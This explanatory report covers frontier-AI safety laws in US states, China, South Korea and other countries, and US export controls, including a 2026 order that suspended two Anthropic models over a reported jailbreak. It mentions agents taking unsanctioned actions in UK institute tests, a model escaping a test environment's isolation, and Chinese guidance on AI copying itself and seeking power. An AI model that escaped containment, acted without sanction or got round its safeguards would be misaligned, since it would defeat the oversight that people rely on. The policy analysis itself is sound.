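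The amended act bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. This requirement resembles licensing, but the statement contains only names, addresses, major owners and contact details, and the act does not list a model's danger as a ground on which the office could refuse it. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, on top of any fees it owes.

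### Illinois and the annual audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 and said that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to (WTTW News, *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the act as a third law based on the same regulatory template. The act's definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents match California's almost word for word.

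The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds a compulsory independent audit, the first in any state according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. A large developer must hire an outside body every year to check its compliance with the Act's section on frameworks and transparency. The auditor must determine whether the developer has substantially complied, describe and explain any material deviations, and recommend improvements. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have real authority.

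If a company's framework promises that a named safety officer will approve every release, an auditor could check the records, find that a product manager overruled the officer twice, and publish the fact. That would be valuable, and outsiders could hardly have discovered it. But if the company set its threshold for biological weapons far too high and stuck to it, the auditor could still report full compliance, because the auditor does not have to judge whether the company's promises were good enough. SB 1047's auditors would also have checked for reasonable care.

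The audit also does not cover the act's separate section on incident reports. An auditor may examine how the company identifies and responds to incidents, because the framework must cover this, but the act does not require an opinion on whether the company reported every incident it should have to the state.

The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier-model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay for the audit, but the payment cannot depend on the result. These rules would exclude a shareholder but do not clearly exclude a consultancy that earns far more from the same developer for other services. The developer also chooses its own auditor and can choose a different one the following year. Accountancy has had the same problem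 for generations, but it has settled standards for what a good audit is. The Illinois act refers to "generally accepted auditing standards", though hardly any exist yet for AI safety.

The auditor gets access to all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may impose security measures, such as allowing inspection only on its premises and restricting notes and copies. Some of these measures are sensible, since a stolen auditor's laptop could expose security details. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. State officials can ask to see the report, but the act also allows redactions in the version they receive, so the attorney general might never see the most important parts.

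The duties begin in stages. When the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, large developers must have a disclosure statement like New York's and renew it annually. Transparency reports appear to be due from the same date, since the act gives them no later one. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. The framework and audit duties begin on 1 January 2028, but a company that later grows large enough has 90 days before its audit duty begins. The act sets no deadline for auditors to finish, so the first published audit report could arrive well into 2028.

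The law firm Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* confirms the penalties, which are the same as New York's. Only the attorney general can seek them. Failing to have the audit done is itself a violation. The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed text, the version before final passage, has whistleblower protections close to California's but without the special burden of proof on the employer.

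| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since 1 January 2026 | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| Catastrophic threshold | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion | Same | Same |
| Ordinary incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
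| Deadline when there is imminent danger to people | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on the developer's own reasonable schedule | Every three months, or on a schedule the state agrees to | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Registration with the state | No | Every two years | Every year |
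| Special whistleblower rules | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Required shutdown capability | No | No | No |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | No | No; removed in March 2026 | No |

A large developer will probably write one framework for all three states and follow the strictest deadline everywhere. The 72-hour limit would then be the effective one from January 2027, and an Illinois audit would examine much the same document that California's attorney general can enforce.

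### California's auditor laws and Utah's failed bill

California has since prepared for audits without requiring them. On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. According to the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, that law takes effect on 1 January and creates a voluntary framework under the state's Government Operations Agency for "independent verification organizations", outside bodies that assess AI systems and models. It sets requirements for their expertise, methods and independence. The agency will also bring together working groups to help identify safety standards.

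California's AB 1405, now enacted, creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, as CIO Dive reported. Under the state's usual rule, it would take effect in January 2027. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *AB 1405* describes a 2025 version that defined a "covered audit" as one that a state statute requires an independent third party to carry out. SB 53 requires no audit, so if the signed law kept that definition, a frontier developer's voluntary safety audit in California would not be a covered audit.

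Illinois has created demand for auditors but has not said how to identify good ones. California is developing a way to do that, but a company there can decline to be verified if it expects a bad result. A future California bill could combine the two approaches by adding one sentence to SB 53.

Utah's legislature considered a similar bill in early 2026. HB 286, from the Republican representative Doug Fiefia, would have required large developers to publish and follow plans for protecting the public from catastrophic risks and for protecting children, and would have shielded whistleblowers. The White House told state senators in February that it categorically opposed the bill, and the legislature ended its session without passing it. CSIS found that the moderate state bills had become law and the burdensome ones had failed. HB 286 does not fit that pattern well, since its safety duties were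 no heavier in kind than California's. White House opposition seems to explain the bill's failure better than how burdensome it was.

### Evidence of compliance so far

Only SB 53 has been in force long enough to produce any evidence, and the act keeps most of that evidence private. Incident reports, internal-use summaries and whistleblower reports are exempt from California's public records law, so nobody outside the state government can yet tell how many incidents, if any, developers have reported. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised, combined information about incidents every year. The attorney general's first report on whistleblowers is due from the same date.

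The published documents are easier to check. Anthropic issued a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, and other large developers have public frameworks too. Most of them had published such documents before any law required it, so the frameworks' existence is weak evidence of the law's effect. Better evidence would be a company changing what it does because its framework had become enforceable, but outsiders would have trouble seeing that.

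In the best-known allegation of a breach, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed in February 2026 that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as having high cybersecurity capability. The group read OpenAI's framework as requiring safeguards against misaligned behaviour for any model at that level, and said the company had released this one without them. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards to apply only to models that could also act autonomously over long periods, which it believed this model could not do. It said it was confident that it had complied with the law.

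A court would have to decide what the framework meant when OpenAI released the model. If the Midas Project's reading is right, OpenAI broke a promise that the act made binding. If the text was ambiguous, OpenAI benefits from its own unclear drafting, which is a poor incentive for a safety law to create. The act does not allow the Midas Project to sue. The attorney general can sue for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but does not appear to have sued OpenAI or any other developer under SB 53.

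## Laws in China, South Korea and other countries, 2023 to 2026

China has had binding rules on generative AI since August 2023, more than two years before California's SB 53 took effect. They mainly control the content that services provide to the public. The Chinese texts on loss of control and emergency stopping are guidance, so officials can't punish a developer merely for ignoring them. South Korea has a binding law with a compute threshold, while Japan and the United Kingdom have so far placed no binding safety duties on the developers of the most capable models.

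### China's binding rules

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. Under Article 17, a provider whose model could sway public opinion or mobilise people must register it and pass a security assessment before release (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2026). The provider must show that the model upholds core socialist values, avoids discrimination, respects individual rights and is adequately transparent and reliable.

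This is closer to licensing than any of the US state laws, because a company can't launch the service until the service passes. But the criteria cover a chatbot's answers about politics and not catastrophic risk, so a chatbot could pass without anyone testing whether it can help make a nerve agent.

The measures don't mention loss of control or require a shutdown capability. But Article 14 requires a provider that finds illegal content to stop generating and transmitting it, and Article 21 lets regulators suspend a service if the provider refuses to correct a violation or the case is serious. California's SB 53 gives state officials no power to suspend a service. Chinese regulators can do so only if a provider breaches the measures, so a dangerous capability alone would not be enough. The measures also exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in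 mainland China, so they don't cover internal use.

China's amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026. Zhang and colleagues note that it adds language on monitoring and assessing AI risks and on security oversight. The new article directs the state to strengthen this work but places no specific duty on developers to keep control of a model or be able to stop it. Companies that run networks still have ordinary security duties, and the amendments raised the maximum fine for failures with especially serious consequences to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million). If an agent escaped through badly secured servers and disabled a power grid, the regulator might fine the company for poor security, but the law has no separate offence of losing control of an AI system.

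The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard, took effect on 1 November 2025. It covers 31 risks, including banned content, discrimination and unreliable service. Under the standard, providers should also have a way to respond quickly to emergencies. Compliance is officially only recommended, but the standard sets out criteria for the assessments that the 2023 measures require, so a company that ignored it might struggle to pass them. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the text, doubted that officials could enforce its stricter parts given the intense competition among Chinese companies and the speed at which they release new models.

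### Guidance on losing control

China's most direct statements on catastrophic risk are in its non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, wrote it under the internet regulator's guidance. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, the first version, in September 2024, said that future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself and seek power. Version 2.0, a year later, added that this could follow a sudden leap in intelligence.

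Version 2.0 calls for a human control system at critical stages, so that people keep the final decision. It also suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations, according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025). In stock markets, a circuit breaker automatically halts trading when prices fall too far. An AI equivalent would presumably cut off a system that crossed a preset limit, while one-click control would let a person decide when to do so.

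Neither tool would work on copies of a model on other people's computers, a serious gap because the country's developers publish so many open-weight models. The framework warns that these models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. It proposes better assessment of the flaws that open-weight models pass on, a remedy Sheehan and Singer call unsatisfying. It also advises developers to exclude sensitive nuclear, biological, chemical and missile data from training.

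Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States would. They note that TC260 drafted a plan for the necessary standards only four months after the first version appeared. But the finished standards they mention cover the labelling of AI-generated content, which is much easier to specify than an emergency stop. Drafters of a binding rule would also need a definition of AI loss of control, and Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established one in Chinese-language writing.

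TC260 also issued emergency guidelines for generative AI services in September 2025. The guidelines sort incidents into four levels of severity, recommend automated monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs, and divide the response into four phases, from prevention to recovery. Zhang and colleagues think the weakest part of the Chinese system is prevention while a model is still in development. They want regulators to require tests for catastrophic risk and to make each frontier developer maintain a frontier AI framework, as California does.

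Version 3.0 of the governance framework, published in September 2026, keeps the principle of preventing loss of control and adds an appendix on managing the risks of agents. Its preface warns that models have begun to show signs of recursive self-improvement, and that people might be unable to predict or control the technology's speed and direction (TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026)). This version isn't mandatory either, but the legal scholar Wen Yuheng said in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that regulators may follow it when they supervise companies.

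### China's 2026 policy on agents

On 8 May 2026, China's internet regulator, economic planning commission and industry ministry issued a joint policy on AI agents. They listed "operational loss of control" as a security risk and asked developers to get better at detecting, interrupting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, according to Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*. Under the policy, users should know which decisions an agent makes on its own and should keep the final say. As with the EU's stop button, blocking one agent would not shut down the model behind it.

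Reports differ on how binding the policy is. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) calls it implementation guidelines. City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations* describes rules under which high-risk sectors, such as healthcare and public safety, will face mandatory standards, government filing and product recalls. Both accounts could be accurate if the policy announces binding requirements that officials have not yet written. Outlook India reports that China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which supports this reading. Until such a standard takes effect, a developer that ignored the policy would probably face a penalty only if it also broke another law.

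Chinese companies react quickly to binding rules. In April 2026 five government departments adopted regulations that require security assessments and algorithm filings for services that imitate human companions, according to Xinhua's *China accelerates AI agent governance amid emerging security risks*. *Are we human?* (Chen, 2026) reported that ByteDance and Alibaba moved to disable customised humanlike agents before the regulations took effect on 15 July. Companies might respond similarly to a binding standard on emergency stopping, though building reliable controls is harder than switching off a chatbot feature. In August a Chinese foreign ministry official said the country was speeding up research into broader AI legislation.

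### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since 22 January 2026. Under its enforcement decree, the act's strictest safety duties apply to systems that were trained with at least 10^26 operations, are state of the art, and pose a risk of sufficiently severe effects. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this test with the EU's presumption of systemic risk, which requires only 10^25 operations. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would normally be covered in Europe and exempt in South Korea. A model above the Korean threshold might also stop being covered once newer models overtook it and it was no longer state of the art.

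The company responsible for a covered system must identify, assess and reduce the system's risks throughout its life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the science ministry. The act doesn't name weapons or loss of control as risks to assess, require a shutdown capability, or create a channel for reporting serious incidents. Schwab and colleagues found the only such channel in voluntary guidelines for financial companies, which ask them to tell their supervisor immediately about an AI incident that could threaten the financial system. In July 2026 the government was consulting on a further notice for companies above the compute threshold, which may fill part of the gap.

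The ministry can order a company to stop or correct a violation. A company that disobeys risks a fine of up to 30 million won, about $20,000. The government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, so the earliest would come in 2027. The fine is small for a company that can afford to train a model with 10^26 operations, so the law's effect depends much more on whether foreign developers want to stay on good terms with the ministry. Most or all of these companies are foreign. On the compute estimates that Schwab and colleagues used, no developer based in South Korea had trained a model above 10^26 operations by 30 July 2026.

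### Japan and the United Kingdom

Japan's AI Promotion Act, passed in May 2025 and now in force, has no compute threshold, compulsory tests for catastrophic risk, shutdown requirement or penalties. It asks companies to cooperate with government policy and lets the government investigate harm to people's rights and then advise the companies involved. The government thought Japan was falling behind in developing and using AI, and preferred to encourage investment and rely on existing laws and guidance.

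Government guidance in Japan may have more influence than its legal status suggests. An expert interviewed by Schwab and colleagues said that companies take a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". A 2026 guideline on government purchases of generative AI requires checks before release and after a major model update, but it does not bind companies that sell nothing to the government.

The UK's Labour government promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful AI models when it took office in July 2024, but it had not introduced a bill by September 2026. Ministers have argued that existing regulators should oversee most AI at the point of use, and they have made economic growth central to AI policy. Regulating at the point of use has the same problem as the European Commission's 2021 proposal, because no existing regulator is clearly responsible for a general-purpose chatbot.

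The UK has the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models for dangerous abilities. Companies choose which models to submit, and the institute can publish its findings but has no power to delay a release or make companies change anything. In July 2026 it reported nineteen events across ten test runs in which agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. A month later Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, got past the isolation of one of the institute's test environments, according to The Straits Times.

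In September 2026 the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. The committee can't compel the government to introduce a bill. Its proposal would help with catastrophic risk only if the new regulator had authority over models as well as their uses.

### Twenty jurisdictions compared

Schwab and colleagues looked for rules on general-purpose AI in nineteen countries and the EU. They chose places that are important markets or rule-makers but have no frontier developer, so they excluded the United States and China. Five researchers searched official texts adopted or published by 30 July 2026, and outside experts checked the findings for each jurisdiction.

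A text qualified if it defined general-purpose AI or a type of it, such as generative AI, or if its provisions addressed risks specific to such systems. A clause on loss of control or on help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons was enough, even in a text about AI in general. The researchers recorded provisions on four subjects: assessing large-scale risks, testing and verification, prohibitions and their monitoring, and reporting serious incidents. They normally made one record for each section of a text. If a completed search found nothing on a subject, they recorded that too.

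Of the 382 provisions found in 101 texts, only 85 (22 per cent) are binding, and the EU and Brazil have more than half of those. The UK has twelve, all in laws on online safety and crime, and none of them places a duty on a model's developer.

Few provisions address severe risks. Eleven risk-assessment provisions cover loss of control and eleven cover weapons, and some may cover both. Few of these can be binding, because only ten risk-assessment provisions of any kind are in binding law, and five of those are Korean and mention no catastrophic risk. Of the 127 prohibitions in the study, one concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and none concerns offensive cyber capability. Most of the prohibitions on loss of control are in ethics documents from the United Arab Emirates that have no legal force.

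Only four provisions call for tests of whether people can stop or override a system. Three are in an assessment framework that government agencies in the Australian state of New South Wales must use, and the fourth is in Indian guidelines. Under the Australian framework, agencies must ask whether a system can be shut down without resistance and whether it shows signs of deception, collusion or self-preservation. This applies to an agency buying a chatbot, but the framework doesn't require the company that built the underlying model to answer the agency's questions.

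The counts show how many sections deal with a subject, not how strict the rules are, because a long section and a short one each normally produce one record. The categories draw partly on EU law, which helps to explain why the EU scores best. The study leaves out military and national security rules, and its definition of incident reporting excludes near misses. It covers what texts require rather than what officials do, so the Japanese habit of obeying guidance appears only because an interviewee mentioned it. None of the researchers read Korean well, and they relied on AI-assisted translation with checks. The paper is inconsistent about South Korea. Its abstract says that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer, but its detailed findings list Article 30 of the Korean act as one. The broad result, that few binding rules apply to developers, holds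 either way.

People disagree about whether this is a failure. The policy analyst Anton Leicht, whose argument the study discusses, thinks countries without frontier developers can do little to constrain companies abroad and should concentrate on how AI is used at home. Most of the twenty countries already do, but rules on use don't let them control what dangerous knowledge a model acquires in training.

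The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the only binding international treaty on AI. It opened for signature in September 2024 and needs five ratifications to enter into force. Article 16 requires governments to assess and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, taking account of how severe and likely the harm is. They must also consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. The treaty has no specific provisions on loss of control or help with weapons of mass destruction, which is partly why Schwab and colleagues left it out of their count.

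## Export rules, from chips to access to models, 2022 to 2026

In June 2026 the US government forced two of the world's most capable AI models offline for about eighteen days, although no American AI statute gave it that power. It used export law, which restricts what people may send, sell or show to foreigners. Since 2022 the government has applied this law mainly to advanced chips bound for China, and rarely to models.

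### Listed items, foreign persons and licences

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of civilian goods, software and technology that could have military uses. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, its destination, who will receive it and what they will do with it. BIS reviews some applications under a "presumption of denial", meaning it normally rejects them. Exporting without a required licence can lead to civil penalties, and to up to 20 years in prison if the violation is wilful.

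An export can also happen inside the United States. If an engineer in California gives controlled chip designs to a Chinese colleague who is not a permanent resident, the law treats this as an export to China, known as a "deemed export".

BIS can control an item that isn't on its list by privately sending a company an "is informed" letter, which tells it that it now needs a licence. These letters take effect at once, without public consultation. Commerce has sent them fairly regularly over sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often as a first step towards a public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

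### The chip controls

On 7 October 2022 BIS restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them, and it tightened the rules a year later. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains that the second set covered less powerful chips and extended licence requirements to 43 countries, to catch goods passing through third countries. BIS also replaced its test of how fast chips exchange data with a measure of computing power relative to chip size. Under the old test, a manufacturer could keep selling a chip to China by slowing its connections to other chips, without reducing its computing power.

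BIS said it aimed to deny China chips "critical for military advantage", a goal rooted in rivalry between states. A Chinese hospital would need a licence to get the chips, while an American extremist group could buy them at home without one. The controls may still reduce catastrophic risk indirectly by limiting how many developers can train a frontier model.

The controls have also shifted with trade policy. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China.

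### The AI Diffusion rule

BIS announced the AI Diffusion rule on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. It was the first US export rule to put model weights on the control list, but BIS never enforced it.

The rule covered the unpublished weights of "closed" models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Sending such weights to any country would have required a licence unless an exception applied. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) lists 18 allies, among them Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, for which BIS would presume approval. BIS would presume denial for all other countries. A developer would not have needed a licence to let a customer in Brazil use a chatbot running on servers in Virginia, because the customer would not have received a copy of the weights.

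The rule also divided countries into three groups for chip exports. The 18 allies could buy without limit, while China and other countries under US arms embargoes could expect to be refused. Most other countries each had a default allowance of 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP), BIS's measure of a chip's computing power, according to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). That allowance equalled roughly 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

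Data-centre operators could avoid the allowance by joining an approval scheme with security and reporting conditions. One of the conditions for operators seeking approval to build around the world was to keep at least 75 per cent of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied and partner countries, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). This would have kept most of the largest clusters, and the models on them, in places where the US government or a close partner could inspect or protect them.

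The Diffusion rule had more mixed aims than the chip controls. BIS wanted to keep advanced models away from malicious actors, and Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) notes that the rule's background discussion named sophisticated offensive cyber operations and human rights violations. These are misuse risks regardless of who the attacker is. But the rule sorted buyers by country, and criminal gangs can operate even in reliable allied countries. The rule also did not address losing control of a model.

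On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, BIS said it would rescind the rule because it stifled American innovation. BIS formally rescinded it eighteen months later, in the remote-computing rule of November 2026.

### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks and was available to the public. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners for defensive security work.

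Three days later, at 5:21 pm Washington time, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to a copy described in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), the letter required a licence, until further notice, to export either model to any destination or to release it to any "foreign person" anywhere. It threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

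The letter did not order a shutdown, and Americans and permanent residents could lawfully have kept using both models. But the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It therefore disabled both models for everyone that night. The order also barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the models, potentially including some of the engineers who would have to fix the fault.

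In a letter on 26 June, Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for supplying Mythos to a list of approved organisations and their foreign staff, and to Anthropic's foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to the letter as quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The requirement remained for Fable. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and public access to Fable returned on 1 July.

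### What the government and the company said

David Sacks, a White House adviser, gave the government's first public account. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), he said that a partner trusted by both the government and Anthropic, reportedly Amazon, had shown officials a "jailbreak", a way of getting round Fable's safeguards. Sacks said the flaw could make a cyber weapon usable. He said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the model or withdraw it, and had acted reluctantly after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. Officials also told the *Wall Street Journal* that they had spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade the company, according to Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic's AI model*.

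BIS head Jeffrey Kessler defended the decision before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reported that he said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". He would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. When the controls ended, Lutnick had said on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, a non-technical use of the word (Bove, 2026).

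Anthropic described a much smaller problem in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). It said the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, and had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. The company later tested other models against Amazon's report, and several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities. Fable had also written code showing how to exploit one flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

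The two sides also disagree about how much warning the company had. A source familiar with Anthropic's position told *Fortune* that the company had 90 minutes to remove the model and had heard nothing beforehand about a national security threat. Both versions could be partly true if a day of argument ended in a 90-minute ultimatum. Semafor reported that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. The basis for this suspicion is unclear, and Anthropic says officials never raised it.

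On the technical question, the public evidence better supports Anthropic's account. Anthropic named the models it tested, while the government has published no evaluation. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a large commercial interest in the result. The settlement is also consistent with the flaw being narrow. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocks more coding requests that are harmless. It promised the government earlier access to future models, quick notice of serious jailbreaks and computing power for testing. However, a government anxious to end an embarrassing outage might have accepted the same terms for a more serious flaw.

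### Is answering a question an export?

The letter's legal basis was doubtful. It cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including China and Russia, yet it applied to all foreigners. Reuters' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US crackdown, source says* (2026) quotes Jimmy Goodrich, an export-control specialist at the University of California, pointing out that the letter barred even Canadian and British employees from research.

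It is harder to say what Anthropic exports when a foreigner uses its model. Rozenshtein considers three possibilities. The weights are plainly technology, but they stay on the company's servers, so controlling them wouldn't affect ordinary customers. Particular answers might count as technology if they contained information needed to build or use a controlled item, such as attack software, but that would justify controlling only those answers. The third possibility is access to the running model, which the order restricted, but export law has not traditionally covered remote use of American software.

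Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the access theory strained. A deemed export requires the "release" of technology or source code, and BIS said in 2016 that merely potential access is not a release. Fable users see the model's answers but not its weights. Commerce could reply that a rival can use distillation to copy much of a model's ability from its answers. But a skilled engineer can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, and the regulations don't treat giving a foreigner the program as a deemed export. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so there was little left for a judge to undo.

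### Halting a model without a shutdown law

The government's letter halted a frontier model within hours, although no law required Anthropic to have the shutdown capability that SB 1047 would have required. The letter worked because Anthropic controlled the machines or could tell its cloud partners to cut off access. If Anthropic had published the weights, the letter would not have stopped downloaded copies from running.

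As a safety measure, export law also restricted the wrong group of people. An American criminal could misuse a jailbroken model as easily as a foreign criminal could, but the letter did not restrict Americans' access. A company able to check nationality could comply with the next letter by cutting off only foreigners, leaving a dangerous model available to more than 300 million people.

No one said how dangerous a model must be before it needs a licence. A rule covering any model whose safeguards can be bypassed to find software flaws would apply to nearly every leading model. Anthropic's results suggest that Fable would be exempt if the rule covered only models where a bypass gives attackers abilities they can't get elsewhere. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Commerce a letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, asking for its evidence, its criteria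 for lifting the order and whether it had tested other models against the same standard. They also asked whether it had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act prescribes for controls on emerging technology. Kessler later told Congress that no interagency review had taken place and that none was necessary.

Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it objected that this order lacked a transparent and fair process set by statute and grounded in technical facts. The government's best defense is that it had to act quickly. If the flaw had been as serious as Sacks said, a month of hearings would have given attackers a month to use it, and Christakis (2026) accepts in *The Anthropic episode* that the concern may have been legitimate. But the need for speed does not explain the absence of written reasons, a time limit or a prompt review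 after the order took effect, because none of these would have delayed it.

Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the government has neither a trusted process for evaluating these models nor proportionate remedies for the faults it finds. A narrower remedy might have been enough, such as giving Anthropic two days to block the technique and requiring it to switch off Fable's coding functions in the meantime. Export law offers only a licence requirement, whose scope officials can widen or narrow.

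The order has probably made other companies more cooperative. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. Kessler said that after June, companies knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the scheme. On the day some companies regained access to Mythos, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. A voluntary scheme backed by such a threat begins to resemble licensing, but without published grounds for refusal or a right of appeal. Several bills in Congress would write a power to suspend models into law.

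### Rented chips and the rule of November 2026

Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips found they could rent them in other countries. In its 2023 rules, BIS barred exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not specify whether this included a data centre in Malaysia that rented computing time to a Chinese company. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips.

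On 16 November 2026 BIS released an interim final rule on remote access to advanced computing, to take effect on publication in the Federal Register. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives 19 November as the expected publication date. The rule requires a supplier to get a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Several linked data centres count as one. If a data centre won't say who its customers are, the supplier must assume that it will provide more than this amount to such companies.

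The rule's threshold equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At full speed and a numerical precision common in training, that many chips would need more than four years to reach 10^26 operations, so the rule covers far more than the training of frontier models. It exempts systems that only recommend products or content, which suggests that BIS distinguishes between uses, but the rule has no test for biological, cyber or loss-of-control risk.

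Data centres that already supply significant computing power to these companies have 90 days from the effective date to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. US-headquartered recipients are exempt if their suppliers report monthly.

BIS may lack the authority for part of this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that the bureau used to describe providing computing capacity as a service outside its regulations. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export law to remote use of controlled technology. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it has not become law. BIS nevertheless maintains that the 2023 rules already barred these rentals. The Anthropic order raised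 much the same question because it also treated remote use as an export.

### Proposals before Congress, and location checks

In early December 2026 members of Congress were trying to add chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, with the support of both party leaders in the House. Interest had grown after a scandal over links between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a woman whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. The restrictions had not become law.

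The revised AI OVERWATCH Act would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them, according to Lau and colleagues. It would remove the discretion the administration used to approve H200 sales. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would require advanced chips to include location verification. Legislators were also considering parts of the MATCH Act and the BLADE Act.

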